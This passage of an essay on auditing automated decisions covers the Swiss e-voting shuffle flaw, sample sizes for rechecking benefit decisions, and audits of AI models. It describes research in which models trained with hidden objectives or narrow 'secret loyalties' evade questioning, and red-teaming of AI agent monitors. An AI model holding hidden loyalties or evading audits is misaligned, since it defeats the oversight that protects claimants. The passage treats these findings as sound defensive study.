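Reviewers missed such a fault in Switzerland. In February 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the source code of a new internet voting system it had developed with the Spanish company Scytl. A federal ordinance required this and gave anyone the right to run the code and write about it. Swiss Post also offered up to 150,000 francs for major vulnerabilities, according to Tech Monitor.

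The system was supposed to prove that its results were correct. Votes arrived encrypted, and several servers shuffled them in turn before decryption so that nobody could connect a vote with a voter. Because a dishonest server could swap votes while shuffling, each server had to produce a mathematical proof that it had output the same votes it received. The design was meant to guarantee a correct result as long as at least one server was honest.

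Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found that a dishonest server in a new Swiss voting system could change votes and still produce a proof that the auditors' check would accept. On 12 March 2019, the Swiss government confirmed that the flaw would have made tampering impossible to detect and that the system didn't meet the legal requirements (Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw*). The University of Melbourne's *Researchers find trapdoor in SwissVote election system* explains that the people who could have used the flaw were insiders who ran or built the system. The flaw didn't let anyone break in. The system was still awaiting certification, so it had not yet decided any election.

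Lewis asked why earlier audits had missed the flaw, according to CyberScoop. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, may partly explain why. For one of several flaws it describes, the report containing the system's security proof set out a sound method, but the programmers had followed a different document that set out a faulty one. An auditor who checked only the security proof would have found nothing wrong. The researchers saw no evidence either way on whether anyone had planted the shuffling flaw, and pointed out that a clever saboteur would choose one that looked like an accident.

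The government said in March that the older system, which four cantons were using, was unaffected. But another of the flaws did affect it, and voters couldn't use the system in the vote of 19 May (Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*). In New South Wales, which used software from the same supplier, officials had to install an emergency fix during a state election.

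The discovery depended partly on luck. To get the official copy, researchers had to sign an agreement restricting when they could publish a vulnerability. Lewis and her colleagues refused and used a leaked copy instead, according to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*.

### Checking the result instead of the software

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of the US standards institute NIST, had already proposed a way to reduce the harm from faults that reviewers miss. Their 2006 paper, *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

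In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) argues that voting software is too complex for anyone to prove it free of faults at a price that election budgets would cover, so one should assume that it contains a fault the testers have missed. A voting system depends on its software if an adversary who can secretly replace any of that software could change the result without fear of discovery. Rivest's advice is to "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Officials therefore need evidence that the software can't alter, such as paper ballots that voters have filled in by hand. A scanner may miscount these ballots, but people can count them again.

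He thinks testing the machines alongside a real election is a poor substitute, because malicious code might recognise the test. He also points out that proving which software is running doesn't prove that it has no errors. He believes well-designed cryptographic proofs can replace paper, but the Swiss case shows how hard it is to tell whether a design is good.

For housing benefit, the equivalent of the paper ballot is evidence from outside the system, such as a payslip from Leila's employer or a tenancy agreement from her landlord. An official who took her income from the register would only repeat a falsified figure. An independent office could recheck a random sample of decisions in this way:

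1. The ministry fixes the list of the month's decisions and publishes its fingerprint.
2. The office draws cases at random in public, for example by throwing dice, as election officials in Colorado do.
3. Caseworkers who don't know the system's answer decide each case again from the law and the original evidence.

The order matters because someone who knew the sample in advance could correct those cases and leave the rest. The list also has to be complete. Rivest gives the example of an electronic voter register that leaves no paper record, so nobody can check whether the number of ballots is right. If the benefits app dropped some claims before they reached the list, a sample from the list would never include them. A numbered receipt would let each applicant check that her claim was on the list.

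Rivest also distinguishes detecting a wrong result from being able to correct it without rerunning the election. Paper ballots allow both. Likewise, a ministry that kept Leila's evidence can pay her what she is owed, but if it kept only a record that something went wrong, she has to apply again.

Some manipulation falls outside the principle. Voting software might display one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others. A recount would not detect this, because there is no correct outcome until the voter has chosen. If an app used discouraging language in certain districts, people there might never apply, and there would be no decision to recheck.

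### How many decisions to recheck

If somebody has altered a share p of the decisions, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one with 95% probability, the auditor therefore needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

If 1% of decisions are altered, auditors would need to check 299 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.01% are altered, they would need to check about 30,000. At an hour and a half per claim, one caseworker could do the smaller audit in a few months, but the larger one would take about 30 caseworkers a year. Detecting the instruction that wrongly refuses one claim in 200 would take 598 checks, twice as many as the smaller audit.

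These numbers hold only if the auditor can tell an altered case from an ordinary error. Suppose the system normally gets 5% of claims wrong. The 598 checks would turn up about 30 ordinary errors and three altered cases, and the auditor couldn't tell which were which. The tampering would have raised the error rate from 5% to about 5.5%. To have a 95% chance of detecting that rise, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, she would need about 21,500 checks, even if she knew the usual error rate exactly.

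She can do much better if she knows where to look. Suppose all the wrongly refused households live in 30 districts that produce a tenth of the claims. The error rate there would be about 10%, and about 290 checks in those districts would be enough to detect it. But she has to choose the districts for a good reason, such as how they voted, before she sees the results. If she tried a hundred arbitrary groupings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she should expect five false alarms.

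### When the target is ten people

This kind of audit is much less likely to catch a minister who wants to punish ten critics. If all ten have claims among the year's million, an audit of 299 random claims has about a 0.3% chance of including at least one of them, and even 30,000 checks have only a 26% chance. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to recheck about 259,000 claims, and she would also find about 13,000 ordinary errors.

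Election auditors can usually choose a sample large enough to detect tampering that would change the winner, because an attacker has to alter enough votes to overcome the margin of victory. A benefits ministry makes a million separate decisions a year, and a person can lose her home because of a single wrong one. Tampering can therefore do serious harm even when it affects too few decisions for a sample to detect reliably.

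Appeals are better at finding such cases because the ten critics know that something is wrong. If each has a 50% chance of appealing, and a tribunal that sees the original evidence recognises the error 80% of the time, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one wins. But the tribunal may treat the error as one of the ordinary mistakes a large system makes. The Horizon subpostmasters needed years to find one another and compare their cases. A complaints office that receives every successful appeal could look for what the claimants have in common.

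It could also ask the auditor to rerun the file with only the name changed. If the system refuses a journalist but pays an invented person with identical documents, that is strong evidence that somebody is manipulating the decisions. For a fair test, the auditor needs the stored input and the exact version of the system that made the decision. Gleb Tsipursky, who proposed the authority ladder, argues in the Mail & Guardian that no supplier's contract should stop auditors or courts from reconstructing what an agent did.

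He also wants people without a smartphone or reliable internet to be able to appeal in person. This is fairer and also helps detect cheating, because if the poorest claimants rarely appeal, cheating them is the least likely to be noticed.

Complaints are of little use against favours, because the minister's friends won't complain about being overpaid. Random checks would probably miss such payments too if there were only a few. The auditor could examine all the largest payments instead, which would at least limit what each friend could receive.

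### Auditing the model

All these checks find tampering only after it has affected someone. Auditors could also examine the model before the ministry uses it. In 2025 Marks and co-authors tested this kind of audit. According to Lamerton and Roger's account, one group of researchers trained models with hidden objectives, and another group tried to discover them with varying degrees of access. Methods that divide a model's internal activity into recognisable features could recover the objectives, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

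This is encouraging for auditors who can study the weights, but a ministry's auditor would have a harder job because she wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. If she is only allowed to question the model, she can miss a narrow secret loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger found in May 2026. They also discuss research that used simple measurements of a model's internal activity to detect planted triggers, but it is not yet known whether this would work on a model trained to deceive.

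The more likely an auditor is to find a hidden loyalty, the more a clean audit should reassure the ministry. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has one. If the audit would find it half the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If the auditor may only ask the model questions and would find one loyalty in fifty, a clean result lowers it only to 0.98%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its model had passed either audit. The ministry's contract should therefore give the auditor access to the weights and the training records.

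### Who audits the auditor

A captor might also try to control the auditor or restrict what she can see and publish. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, deals with all of these risks to some extent. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

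Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, without revealing what was removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). This is useful because readers can at least learn that the auditor objected. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Other evaluators get much less access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, an organisation such as SecureBio carries out a narrow review and needs the company's approval to publish.

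In *Featured Research*, METR states that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR still depends on their goodwill, since a developer that disliked its reports could presumably decline to renew a voluntary arrangement.

Six people can also read only a small part of what a large company produces, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. He would treat the findings as those of a pilot. That seems fair, although small teams can be productive. METR reports that earlier in 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking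 some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may forbid the auditor to copy it or take notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

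The auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who has a reason to be lenient if she wants next year's contract. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of candidates, because ordinary auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience in auditing. The maximum fine for a first violation is one million dollars, at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal law would have the US government license and oversee the auditors. This could make auditors less lenient, but it would give the government influence over people who might have to criticise it.

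Neither arrangement would protect Leila directly. METR studies a developer's models and safety practices, and the Illinois audits check whether a developer has complied with a law that mainly covers catastrophic risks. A benefits ministry would need its own auditor, whom the minister cannot appoint or dismiss, with a budget that parliament sets for several years. The auditor should have read-only access, and only to the files in her sample. Otherwise, a hijacker could use her account to read everyone's records.

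Somebody also has to test the auditor. For example, a court could secretly add 50 deliberately wrong decisions to her sample. If she finds only 30, she misses about 40% of altered cases, and would need 498 checks instead of 299 to catch tampering with 1% of decisions. Another good test is to commission new reviews of a system already in use, as the Swiss government did after the 2019 discovery. Teague and Pereira, who had helped to find the flaws, wrote one of those reviews.

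### What openness gives away

Whatever the ministry shows to outside auditors may also help an attacker. Haines and colleagues argue that without a law that supports open analysis, the only people with a reason to look for flaws are those who would exploit them silently. This argument is convincing for source code, provided that the ministry can repair a flaw before someone exploits it. The ministry can allow time for repairs by publishing the code several months before the system makes any decisions. The researchers found the flaw in Swiss Post's new system before it had been used in a vote, so the government could hold the system back.

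Swiss Post still invites such attacks. In July 2026, people from 107 countries tried for nearly three weeks to break into a copy of its current system. They sent in 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six, none of them critical, and paid out only about 38,000 francs (Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026)). The result is only moderate evidence that the system is secure, since its predecessor had also passed several audits.

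Standing instructions are a harder case. Claimants should be able to read the rules that decide who gets housing benefit, because those rules are effectively law. But if the ministry publishes every pattern that triggers a fraud check, cheats will learn what to avoid. If it keeps the triggers secret, someone could hide a line about 30 districts among them. The ministry could publish the rules on entitlement, show the fraud triggers only to the auditor and the courts for two years, and then publish those too. If it also put a fingerprint of the secret triggers in the public log, journalists would know whenever the triggers changed and could ask the auditor why.

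The case for publishing the weights is weaker, because anyone with a copy can practise misleading the model, and hardly any citizen could find a hidden loyalty in them. It is probably better to let several independent auditors examine them under an agreement. The agreement should protect claimants' data and give the ministry a short, fixed time to repair a flaw before the auditors can publish it. Swiss Post's agreement forbade researchers to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it, so every new message could have extended the delay.
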